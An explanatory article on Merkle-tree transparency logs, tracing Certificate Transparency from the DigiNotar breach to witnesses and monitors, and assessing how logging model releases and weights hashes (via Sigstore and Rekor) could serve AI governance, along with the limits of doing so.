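# Merkle transparency logs as tamper-evident records for AI governance

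## How a Merkle log exposes changes to its records

A transparency log is a publicly readable, append-only list. Its operator can add entries at the end, but nobody, including the operator, can change or remove an old entry without leaving evidence that others can check. The entries sit in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes (short fingerprints of data) whose top value depends on every entry beneath it. The tree is named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who described it in 1979. Engineers first used these logs on a large scale to expose fraudulent website certificates, and later used them for software, as in Sigstore's Rekor. Newer systems and proposals use them to record AI model releases, hashes of the files that hold a model's learned parameters, and the use of computing power. The usefulness of such a record depends on what the tree can prove, which is easiest to see in the original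 web design.

### The DigiNotar break-in

A web certificate is a signed file that ties a website's name to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can check that it has reached the real site. Browser makers trust organisations called certificate authorities to issue these files. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article in the magazine *acmqueue*, pointed out that there are several hundred authorities and that any of them can issue a certificate for any domain name. A single hacked authority therefore puts every website at risk.

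In 2011 an intruder hacked the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, dates the first breach to 17 June and the first rogue certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar's staff noticed on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates they could find, and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the incident. They had missed a certificate for google.com, which an attacker used to impersonate Google to users at 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The public learned of it only on 28 August, when a Gmail user reported a warning from his Chrome browser on a support forum. Chrome had caught the certificate because Google had built extra checks for its own sites into the browser. Most sites lacked this protection.

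The investigators listed 531 rogue certificates and could not rule out more. DigiNotar had generally kept its log files on the servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. They could therefore put little weight on suspicious entries in those files and none on their absence. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, then all at Google, responded by designing a system to detect bad certificates, since they had no way to prevent them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published the design as the experimental specification RFC 6962, *Certificate Transparency* (2013). Authorities would put every certificate they issue into public logs. Browsers would refuse certificates that no log had accepted, and site owners would watch the logs for certificates they had never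 requested.

If the log's operator can secretly edit it, the web has one more organisation to trust, which Laurie listed among the outcomes he wanted to avoid. The designers therefore needed a log that would expose any rewriting by its operator. Crosby and Wallach had already described most of the solution in their 2009 paper *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, in which an untrusted logger must prove on demand that individual events are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. RFC 6962 uses essentially the same tree, except in how it handles trees that are not full.

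### Hashes, signatures and the tree

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. RFC 6962 uses SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and even a small change to the input gives an unrelated output. Finding two different inputs with the same output (a collision) is infeasible.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner of the secret key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so the signer cannot later deny signing the message.

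The tree needs only two rules. Write H for SHA-256 and || for joining strings of bytes end to end. Then:

- the hash of a single entry, a leaf, is H(0x00 || entry);
- the hash of a node with two children is H(0x01 || left || right).

A Merkle tree splits a list of n entries, with n greater than one, into two parts. The number of entries in the first part is the largest power of two below n, and the second part holds the rest. The same rule splits each part until only single entries remain. The operator cannot choose the tree's shape because the number of entries determines it.

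The leading bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent an interior node of the tree from being passed off as an entry. A node's children are two 32-byte hashes, which together make a 64-byte string. Without the prefixes, if someone presented that string as an entry, its leaf hash would equal the node's hash. A dishonest operator could then claim that the log contained an entry that is really part of the tree's interior. Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, describe this as gluing part of a tree into a leaf. With the prefixes, the hash inputs for a leaf and a node always differ in their first byte.

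The hash at the top is the root. At regular intervals, the operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, and publishes the result as a signed tree head. This one signature over a few dozen bytes commits the operator to every entry in the log and their order.

### A log of seven model releases

Suppose an AI developer publishes one model a month from January to July and logs each release. An entry might hold the model's name, a hash of its files and the date. The tree below follows the seven-leaf example in RFC 6962 and uses the same labels, with d0 to d6 for the entries and single letters for the hashes.

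```
                    root
                 /        \
             k                l
           /   \            /   \
         g       h        i       j
        / \     / \      / \      |
       a   b   c   d    e   f     |
       |   |   |   |    |   |     |
       d0  d1  d2  d3   d4  d5    d6
       Jan Feb Mar Apr  May Jun   Jul
```

The largest power of two below seven is four, so January to April go to the left and the other three releases to the right. Those three split again into two and one. The operator first hashes the entries: a = H(0x00 || d0), b = H(0x00 || d1), and so on up to j = H(0x00 || d6). Then come the nodes:

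```
g = H(0x01 || a || b)      k    = H(0x01 || g || h)
h = H(0x01 || c || d)      l    = H(0x01 || i || j)
i = H(0x01 || e || f)      root = H(0x01 || k || l)
```

**Is the April release in the log?** Someone who has the April entry and the signed root can find out without seeing any of the other six. The operator sends an inclusion proof, the list [c, g, l]. These are the hashes that sit beside the path from April's leaf to the top. The checker computes:

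1. d = H(0x00 || d3), from the April entry itself
2. h = H(0x01 || c || d)
3. k = H(0x01 || g || h)
4. root = H(0x01 || k || l)

If the last value equals the root in the signed tree head, April is in the tree. The checker uses the entry's position to determine whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe the procedure in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. April is at position 3, which is 011 in binary. The checker reads the bits from right to left, placing the supplied hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0. An extra rule covers entries at the tree's uneven right-hand edge.

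**Does July's log still contain March's?** At the end of March the log had three entries, and its root was H(0x01 || g || c). That node appears nowhere in the July tree, since c has meanwhile acquired a neighbour and moved down a level. The two trees do share g and c, though, and the consistency proof exploits this. For the step from three entries to seven it is [c, d, g, l]. A checker who kept the March tree head uses the list twice:

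1. H(0x01 || g || c) must equal the March root.
2. h = H(0x01 || c || d), then k = H(0x01 || g || h), then H(0x01 || k || l) must equal the July root.

Both calculations use the same g and c, so the first three entries must be the same in both trees. Some proofs need fewer hashes. For example, a checker who saved the tree head at the end of April already has k, the root of a full tree of four entries, and needs only [l] to check that the July tree extends the April one.

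If the developer and the operator agree in July to replace the February entry with one that names a different file, the new entry will have a new leaf hash, b′. That changes the hashes above it to g′ and k′ and produces a new root. The other hashes stay the same.

If the operator serves the altered entry but keeps the July tree head, the inclusion check fails. Hashing the altered entry with February's proof, [a, h, l], gives the new root, which does not match the one the operator signed.

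A more careful operator would rebuild the tree and sign the new root. The inclusion check would then pass, because the altered entry is in the rebuilt tree, and someone seeing the log for the first time would notice nothing. But the consistency check against the March root would fail. If the operator sends [c, d, g′, l], the second calculation gives the new July root, but the first gives H(0x01 || g′ || c), which is not the March root. Sending the original g instead gives the March root but not the new July root. To pass both calculations, the operator would need a single value that produces both roots, which would require finding a collision in SHA-256.

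This result depends on two conditions. Somebody must have kept the earlier tree head, because the operator is unlikely to provide it, and the kept head protects only the entries it covers. Had the operator rewritten the entry for the May release instead, a checker whose last saved head was from March would have accepted the new tree, while one with a head from June would have detected the change. If nobody checks the log between January and July, the operator can rewrite entries added during those months without being detected.

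### What the checks cost

Certificate logs are too large for everyone to download in full and compare. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* puts the valid certificates of one authority, Let's Encrypt, at about 300 million, or some 300 gigabytes. A Merkle tree reduces the data needed for the check because each level halves the number of entries left to account for. For a log of n entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more.

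| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof, at most | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

Doubling the number of entries in a log adds one 32-byte hash to a proof. For a billion entries, inclusion and consistency proofs are each still under a kilobyte, and a phone can fetch and check them without a noticeable delay. A log of AI model releases would be far smaller, so proof size is not a reason to reject one.

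The Merkle tree has changed less than the protocol around it. The second version of Certificate Transparency, which replaced RFC 6962 in 2021, kept the same tree construction but lets each log choose its hash function. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its original logs on 28 February 2026, and it now runs only logs with a newer interface. That interface serves the tree as plain files, which are cheaper to store and deliver, but the hashes and signatures are still those of 2013. The IETF's draft specification *Merkle Tree Certificates* (July 2026) merges logging with the issuing of certificates, partly because signatures that would withstand quantum computers are so large.

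### Who does what

A submitter sends entries to the log. On the web, the submitter is usually the certificate authority; for a model release, it would be the developer. The log operator adds the entries to the tree, signs the tree heads and answers requests for proofs. A client, such as a browser about to open a site or a program about to load a model, relies on an entry and should refuse anything that is not in the log. A monitor reads every new entry and looks for ones that should not exist. Later designs added a witness, which countersigns a tree head after checking that it extends the last one the witness saw. This makes it harder for the operator to show different people different versions of the log.

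The web version has a gap between the first two roles. Laurie and his colleagues first planned to give the submitter an inclusion proof immediately. But a reliable log runs on several machines in different places, and getting them to agree could take hours or days when something broke. Certificate authorities would not wait that long to issue a certificate. So the operator instead returns a signed timestamp, which promises to add the entry within a set period, and browsers accept it. During that period, a certificate can be in use before anyone can find it in the log. A log that takes in a few model releases a day has little reason to make this compromise, since a developer can presumably wait an hour for an inclusion proof.

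### What the mathematics proves

Dowling and colleagues proved theorems about the checks above. One is that an operator who can present two different lists of entries under the same root must have found a hash collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. The proof compares the two trees from the top down. The roots are equal, so the inputs to the last hash either differ, which is a collision, or match, in which case the comparison moves down a level. Because the lists differ somewhere, the comparison must eventually reach a collision. Dowling and colleagues proved in a similar way that, without finding a collision, an operator cannot produce a valid inclusion proof for an entry missing from the list, or a valid consistency proof between a tree and one that does not extend it. These results hold whether or not the operator is honest. They also proved that, if signatures cannot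 be forged, nobody can frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry it had promised to add.

These proofs show only that an entry is in a tree or that one tree extends another. They don't ensure that a developer submits an entry, that an operator accepts it, or that it is true. The rogue google.com certificate carried a genuine DigiNotar signature, so a log would have accepted it, and the hope was that Google would then see it there. Similarly, if the developer in the example had logged the April release with the hash of a different file, [c, g, l] would still have led to the signed root.

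## What keeps the log operator honest

A consistency proof shows that one tree extends another, but it can't show that the operator has only one tree. A dishonest operator can keep two and show each to a different audience, which engineers call a split view. The theorems about Merkle trees don't rule this out, because both trees are valid.

### Two valid trees

In the earlier example of a log with seven model releases, suppose the operator and the developer want customers to load an altered February model without the regulator noticing.

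1. In February the operator starts two trees. Tree A holds the genuine February entry, with leaf hash b. Tree B holds an entry for the altered file, with leaf hash b′. Every later release goes into both.
2. The operator shows the regulator the signed tree heads of A. That tree has only ever grown, so every consistency proof passes.
3. Customers get the tree heads of B. A customer's program hashes the altered entry with the inclusion proof [a, h, l] and reaches B's root, which carries the operator's genuine signature. The following month's consistency proof passes too.
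4. The regulator reads all seven entries in A and finds nothing wrong.

The scheme's weak point is that the operator has signed two tree heads that each cover seven entries but have different roots. Anyone who obtains both can prove the fraud to a third party, because only the operator could have made the signatures. The operator also cannot return to a single tree undetected, because no later tree extends both A and B. It must keep showing B to every customer who saved a head of B for as long as the log runs. The regulator and the customers therefore only need a way to compare their tree heads.

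### Comparing tree heads

The designers of Certificate Transparency expected clients to pass tree heads to one another, a practice they called gossip, but left the mechanism to a later document. The second part of Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* explains why this failed. Browsers have no obvious way to find and contact each other. The IETF tried to write a specification, found it complicated and abandoned it. The author knew of no browser that had implemented gossip.

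Privacy was another obstacle. If a log signs a new tree head after every certificate, a browser that asks about a particular head reveals which site its user visited. *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) discusses preventing this by limiting how often a log may sign. If a log signed one head an hour and heads older than 14 days were refused, only 336 would be in use at a time, too few to identify a site.

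In Chrome's simpler approach, Google's servers fetched the tree heads, checked them for consistency and sent them to browsers with Chrome's updates. Users had to trust Google for this, but they already trusted it for the browser itself. A log whose users don't already trust a company in this way needs another method of checking tree heads.

### Witnesses

A witness countersigns only tree heads that extend the last one it saw, so a witness that has countersigned a head of tree A will refuse to countersign a head of tree B. The client requires countersignatures, and the operator delivers them with the inclusion proof, so the client doesn't have to contact anyone and no witness learns what the client looked up.

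A witness does little work, since it stores one tree head per log and never reads the entries. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds witnesses to a small public log of encryption keys by changing 43 lines of code, and each new tree head takes less than a second longer. The countersignatures also include a timestamp, so monitors can catch an operator who hides a recent entry by giving them an old tree head.

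If clients accept any k countersignatures out of n, the sets of witnesses for two audiences must overlap in at least 2k − n members. An honest witness in the overlap prevents the operator from showing the two audiences different trees. Valsorda mentions a policy of 3 out of 10, for which the overlap can be empty, so an operator could divide ten honest witnesses between two trees. Monitors would then need to see countersignatures from at least 8 of the 10 to guarantee an overlap with any client's 3.

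Valsorda's own log requires countersignatures from two of its three witnesses, so any two valid sets of countersignatures must have at least one witness in common. The witnesses belong to Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the log. If Geomys turned dishonest, its witness could countersign two conflicting trees, with Google's witness countersigning one and Mullvad's the other, and each audience would see two valid countersignatures. Requiring both outside witnesses would prevent this. The log is a demonstration, not a high-stakes service, but people designing a log for AI developers could easily make the same mistake.

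Public witnesses exist in 2026, though the network is young. The Witness Network, an open project, keeps a shared list of logs, and participating witnesses pick up new logs from it automatically. IPng Networks runs witnesses as a courtesy to developers. Sigsum, a project that logs signatures, now ships its tools with a built-in policy that relies on production logs and witnesses. In April 2026 Google offered only development and staging witnesses, on a best-effort basis, and was still preparing one for production. A new log can get countersignatures for free, but depending on them without a firmer agreement would be unwise.

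### Why a private hash chain is weaker

Many proposals for AI record-keeping use a simpler structure, a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old record changes every later hash. This doesn't give the protection of a transparency log if a company holds the only copy, because the company can change an old record, recompute everything after it and present a chain with no visible fault. Recomputing is fast. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports building and signing a Merkle tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds.

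The "Merkle Weight Chain" is a good test case. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes it for models that go on learning while in use. Despite the name it is a chain and not a tree:

```
h_0 = Hash(W_0)
h_t = Hash(W_t || h_(t-1) || Hash(B_t))
```

According to Nagaraj's Proposition 3.6, any later change to a model's weights from an earlier training step invalidates every hash from that step on, and a validator need only verify the latest hash, the tip, to certify the whole history. In a ten-step test, Nagaraj altered the weights at step 3 by 0.01 and recomputed the chain. All eight hashes from step 3 to the tip at step 10 changed.

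But the recomputed chain was valid. The test revealed the change only because Nagaraj still had the original tip to compare it with, and the proof of the proposition likewise relies on a validator who already holds that tip. The mathematics is right, but the protection comes from the outsider's copy. In Nagaraj's design, the validator keeps hashes from the firm in an append-only store, but the firm sends them only when the model's behaviour has drifted past a threshold. In one simulation, a slowly changing model triggered 29 reports in 500 steps, about one every 17, and the firm could rewrite any entries made since the last report.

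The validator is also, in Nagaraj's words, "the sole external verifier", so everyone else has to trust it to keep the tips safe and not collude with the firm. In banking, where the paper's vocabulary comes from, the validation function is often a department of the same bank, so tips kept there would hardly be held externally.

Verification is also harder than the proposition suggests. To check old weights against the latest hash, the validator must recompute every link in between, and each link requires the full weights from that step. Nagaraj says elsewhere in the paper that storing all those weights is infeasible. With a Merkle tree over hashes of the weights, the validator would need only a short inclusion proof.

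Beshane claims less for a similar system and correctly identifies its limits. In that prototype, a program screens requests to an AI system, and the caller receives a signed receipt for each decision. The prototype groups the records into a chain of signed Merkle trees. A caller who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. Beshane states that without an outside witness, this proves only the integrity of the chain that somebody has observed. The signer can still fork the history or omit records before sealing them into a tree, and the design doesn't prevent someone from replacing the whole record with an older valid copy.

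### What gave Certificate Transparency its force

Witnesses can hold an operator to one tree, but they can't make anyone use the log. Certificate authorities had little reason to, because, as Educated Guesswork points out, logging created work for them and mainly made it harder for them to misbehave. Browsers pressured them to log, since a certificate that browsers reject is worthless to a public website. Chrome rejects any certificate that lacks signed timestamps from at least two approved logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days.

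Chrome and Apple made their rules mandatory in 2018, and the logs grew faster as a result. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that the main logs grew by an average of 4.7 million records a day from January to May 2018, and by 7.8 million a day from June to October.

Browsers can also punish an authority for what the logs reveal. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. After further faults came to light, Chrome began phasing out trust in Symantec's certificates, and by late 2018 it rejected them all. By then Symantec had sold the business to DigiCert. Chrome and Mozilla also decided to stop trusting certificates that the authority Entrust issued after November 2024. The network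 company Cloudflare attributes this to concerns about Entrust's compliance with security standards. The logs supplied evidence against Symantec, and browser makers could act on it because they control authorities' access to users.

### A promise instead of a proof

The browser normally sees a signed timestamp but no inclusion proof, so it can't confirm that the certificate is in the log. The log traditionally has 24 hours after signing to add it. If a dishonest certificate authority colludes with two dishonest logs, the authority can issue a certificate for somebody else's site, and the logs can sign timestamps for it without ever publishing it. The browser will accept the certificate, and the site's owner won't find it in either log.

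A browser that asked a log for an inclusion proof would reveal the site the user is visiting to that log, and logs couldn't handle a request for every connection. The proof may also not exist yet, so the browser would have to store the certificate and check it later. *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* describes how an attacker could exploit this delay by flooding the browser with good certificates until it discarded the bad one unchecked.

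Chrome settled for checking a small share of connections. For each one, it looks up whether Google has a record of the certificate's timestamp, using a query that hides the timestamp among many others. If Google should have a record but doesn't, Chrome sends it the certificate. Educated Guesswork at first concluded that Certificate Transparency had "more or less given up on public verifiability", then softened this to "fairly limited" after a Chrome engineer pointed out the sampling. The softer assessment seems fair. Sampling would probably expose a widely used fake certificate, but only after it had been used and only through Google. It might never expose one used against a handful of people.

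The compromise is avoidable. For example, Google logs the name, version and hash of published modules for the Go programming language. As Valsorda describes, Go's download command verifies an inclusion proof for every module before accepting it.

### Monitors in practice

Even an honestly run log exposes nothing until somebody reads it. Any site owner can in principle do so, but Li and colleagues calculated that even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day in 2018. Most owners therefore rely on monitoring services that let them search by domain name.

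Li and colleagues tested the five services active at the time, searching all five for the 1,000 most popular websites in October 2018 and for 5,000 less popular ones in January 2019. Nobody has a full list of the certificates for a site, so they compared each service with the combined results of all five. The figures below are therefore underestimates if all five missed the same certificate. For the top 1,000 sites, the combined set held 382,051 certificates, covering 982 sites.

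| Monitor | Certificates missed, top 1,000 sites | Sites with incomplete results, of 982 | Certificates missed, sites ranked 500,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 | 6.7% |

The causes were mundane. Some records had waited in crt.sh's backlog for more than a year. Censys had lost data during a migration. SSLMate deliberately refused searches for four very large domains to protect the privacy of their customers, which accounts for many of its missing certificates. Google's service often failed to return certificates that the logs held only in preliminary form. Li and colleagues also ran a separate trial with 102 certificates of their own. Four services returned all of them within eight hours, but Facebook's was still missing 21 after about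 four weeks.

These figures are from 2018, and the services have changed since. Li and colleagues found no fraudulent certificate that had slipped through, and one monitor's published comparisons of tree heads gave no sign that any log had shown different views to different monitors. The logs had worked properly, and the weakness was in how monitors read them. A log with a few model releases a day would avoid the problem of volume, but its readers would still have to recognise a bad entry.

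Cloudflare's experience in 2025 shows that expertise does not guarantee that unauthorized certificates are noticed promptly. The company runs certificate logs and a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates. It also runs a public DNS service, which translates domain names into network addresses, at 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between 18 February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were internal tests. Public discussion began on 1 September 2025, when somebody posted about the certificates on Hacker News. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two direct reports over the next two days and began to respond only after a message to a public mailing list on 3 September.

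The entries had been in public logs for up to eighteen months. Cloudflare's monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses. Its alerts were also so poorly filtered and noisy that the company hadn't turned them on for all its own domains.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla didn't. Most DNS software, unlike browsers, accepts unlogged certificates, so even if Fina hadn't logged these, they would have worked just as well with any such software that trusted it. Cloudflare therefore called the detection lucky. Once people noticed the certificates, Microsoft was blocking the ones it knew about by that evening, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning.

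### When a log breaks

Logs can also fail by accident, as DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log did in 2021 when a single flipped bit corrupted the hash of one entry. The log signed a tree head that included the wrong hash, and outside monitors noticed that the published entries no longer hashed to the signed root. DigiCert could not repair the log, because it would have had to either find an entry that matched the corrupted hash, which is infeasible, or sign a different tree of the same size, which is what a dishonest operator does in a split view. The log stopped accepting new certificates, and Chrome retired it.

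The checks caught a one-bit error among tens of millions of entries. They could not show whether it was an accident or an attack, and the remedy was the same for both. That remedy was workable for the web because every certificate was in more than one log. An AI registry with a single log would have to start a new one, and would need a plan that didn't give its operator an excuse to change earlier records.

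Such failures still happen. IPng Networks lists one of its logs as retired because of a software bug. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes an automatic system that checks logs for availability, inclusion and consistency, and a rotation of engineers who aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours.

Recent and planned changes to certificate logging address several of these weaknesses. Chrome requires logs with the newer file-based interface to add entries within one minute, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. Chrome also plans to accept Merkle Tree Certificates, which contain their own inclusion proofs. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public use of these certificates for early 2027 and the admission of more authorities for the third quarter of that year.

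In *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, DeBlasio (2026) says a standalone certificate of this kind will need signatures from the authority and from a mirror, a full public copy of the log that a different organisation runs. A single mirror's signature doesn't rule out a split view, since an authority could send different trees to two mirrors. But both trees would be public, and a monitor that read every mirror would find them. DeBlasio adds that Chrome has struggled for years to secure enough logging capacity because there is little incentive to run a log, so authorities will at first have to run mirrors for one another.

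### Three conditions

This experience yields three conditions for a log that is meant to hold anyone to account.

- Someone must refuse items that are not in the log. Browsers do this for certificates. Where nobody does, as with most DNS software, a wrongdoer can simply stay out of the log.
- Someone must read the log and be able to recognise an entry that should not exist. For a certificate that is the site's owner, who knows what they requested, and even Cloudflare missed twelve.
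- Outsiders must hold the same root. Witnesses, mirrors or a browser maker's servers can ensure this, but a hash chain inside one company cannot.

Meeting one condition does not ensure that the others are met. A witness will countersign a tree full of false entries as long as the operator only appends to it, and a monitor can spend years checking a tree that no client has seen.

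## Logging model releases and weights hashes

Developers can already log an AI model with tools that Sigstore, the open-source project behind the Rekor log, built for ordinary software. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) adapts Sigstore to models to protect people who download them from public hubs such as Hugging Face. Attackers have posted malware on these hubs and passed off their own models as those of well-known organisations. Researchers have also found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let an attacker upload files under somebody else's name.

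### Signing a model with Sigstore

A published model is usually a folder that holds the weights (the learned parameters) along with settings and other files. To sign and log it:

1. The publisher's software hashes the files in a fixed order and combines the results into a single hash. This serves as the model's weights hash, though it covers everything else in the folder too.
2. The publisher logs in to an account with an approved provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that confirms their identity.
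3. The software creates a new pair of signing keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account, typically for only ten minutes.
4. The software signs the hash with the secret key, which the publisher never needs again.
5. The software sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, which adds them to its tree and returns an inclusion proof.
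6. The publisher puts the signature, certificate and proof in a small file and ships it with the model.

A user's software then hashes the downloaded files and checks them against this small file, without contacting Sigstore. Because the keys are temporary, publishers don't have to store them safely for years. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign with keys they manage themselves, but this method covers fewer than 2% of its models.

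A Rekor entry shows which account signed which hash, without Rekor ever receiving the model, so a publisher can watch the log for signatures it didn't make. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could confirm identities itself and sign every upload by default. That would be convenient, but an attacker who logged in to the hub as the publisher could also sign as the publisher, and the signature would look genuine to every user.

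Sigstore released a second version of Rekor in October 2025. Like the newer certificate logs, it serves its tree as plain files. It accepts only two kinds of entry and leaves timestamps to a separate service. Unlike the first version, it doesn't return a signed promise of inclusion, so clients have to check an inclusion proof.

### What signing costs

Almost all the work is in hashing. For large files, the software of Meiklejohn and colleagues splits the data into pieces of 1 GB, hashes each one, and then hashes the list of results: H(H(C1) || … || H(Cn)). On a machine with 128 virtual processors, a 1 TB file took 800 seconds. Saving that file to disk had taken 4,151 seconds, so hashing added 19%. They also timed nine open models on the same machine, including these five:

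| Model | Size of all files | Hashing | Hashing, signing and logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 0.88 s | 1.36 s |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 1.73 s | 2.23 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167.36 s | 168.26 s |
| falcon-180B | 334 GB | 266.03 s | 266.81 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,940.62 s | 1,941.23 s |

Signing and logging took between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds for every model, mostly spent waiting for Rekor. Model size made little difference because Rekor receives only the hash. Hashing time jumped between gemma-7b and Llama-3.1-70B because the smaller models fit in the machine's 240 GB of memory, while the machine had to read larger ones from disk.

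A company that starts many copies of a model may still object to half an hour of hashing each time. But Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a model while it downloads added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

### Who checks the signatures

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, now has a standard for signing models. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue in this format, and Red Hat ships a tool that can check signatures before a model server starts. But a signed model may not be logged, because the standard also lets publishers sign with an ordinary long-lived key without logging anything.

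Checking model files lags behind signing them. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models, and reports that operators still have to set up checks by hand. KServe usually downloads whatever files the storage location returns and runs them unverified. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe refuse files with the wrong hash or without a signature from an approved party, and the project was still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared. Even with this change, KServe would check the files only once, at the start, and another program with access to the same storage could alter them afterwards.

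Unlike KServe, Apple's Private Cloud Compute automatically refuses servers running unlogged software. Apple introduced the service in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's security documentation, the company records a hash of every production version of the server software in a public append-only log, and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. Before sending a request, a device asks for an attestation, which is a statement of what software the server is running, signed by the server's hardware. The device then encrypts the request so that only servers whose software appears in the log can read it.

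Apple can enforce this because it controls the devices, much as browser makers can refuse unlogged certificates. It also makes the hardware that signs the attestations, so users still have to trust Apple not to build a server that misreports the software it runs. No single party has this much control when a developer's models run on other companies' chips and reach users through other companies' apps.

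### What a logged hash proves

A logged weights hash identifies the exact bytes of a model and shows that the files existed by the time the log operator signed the first tree head covering the entry. It doesn't show how long they had existed before then. A developer could finish a model in January, use it privately for six months and log it in July. The entry also doesn't show who trained the model, because anyone can download an open model, hash it and sign it.

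Any edit to a model's weights produces a new hash, whether somebody retrains the model for months or changes one parameter out of 400 billion. Saving the same weights in a different file format also produces a new hash. A regulator could therefore use a list of hashes to approve models but not to ban them, because anyone could change one number in a banned model and get a hash that isn't on the list.

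A weights hash doesn't describe the model's behaviour. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that users can't learn from a signature alone what a model does or how its publisher made it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI can serve each other, list "Transparent AI = Trustworthy AI" among the field's misconceptions. The survey makes a similar point about data, using a weather report as an example. A system can prove that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

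The hash of an open model identifies files that anyone can download and test. If the model is closed, the hash is only a commitment, a published value that binds the developer to data it keeps secret. Outsiders can't check anything about that data until the developer reveals it or proves something about it.

### The copy that people actually run

Even with open models, many people run a quantized copy instead of the signed files. A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits (often about four instead of sixteen) so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party usually makes the copy and can sign it, but the signature proves only who published it, not that it came from the original weights. To check that, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

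Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often outsiders could do this. They took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything their protocol required, because all of them lacked a description of the computing environment in which the publisher had made the copy. GGUF has no field for this, so the result partly reflects a limitation of the format. An outsider could at least obtain the source material for 148 of the repositories.

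The environment matters because it can change how arithmetic results are rounded. Some compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. The tiny difference can change which scale the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore which bytes it stores.

Liu and Tsai tried to re-create eight quantized files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common four-bit format. After they supplied the compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision for each part, 7 of the 8 files matched bit for bit on x86 processors and 5 of 8 on ARM. Even then, they could not reproduce an older release from another repository.

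The problem looks fixable, since one compiler setting gave identical files on all the platforms Liu and Tsai tested, and the model's error measure rose by only 0.06%. For comparison, Debian, a version of Linux, reached over 96% reproducible packages in its own tests after a decade of work. A log entry for a quantized model would need the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration data and the build settings.

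Accepting near matches instead of exact ones would be risky. A statistical test distinguished random tampering from ordinary rounding differences once the tampering affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but the test missed a targeted edit. Requiring an exact match has limits too, because an attacker can craft original weights that behave well until someone quantizes them, and an honest conversion would reproduce the flaw.

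### Recording how a model was made

Some proposals would log the steps that produced a model as well as the finished files. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design from Intel Labs, covers data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Every step that changes a dataset or model must produce a signed record of its inputs and outputs. Where possible, the step runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can attest to the software it ran. An auditor can compare the chain of records with the expected steps and notice if a contractor skipped one or ran them out of order.

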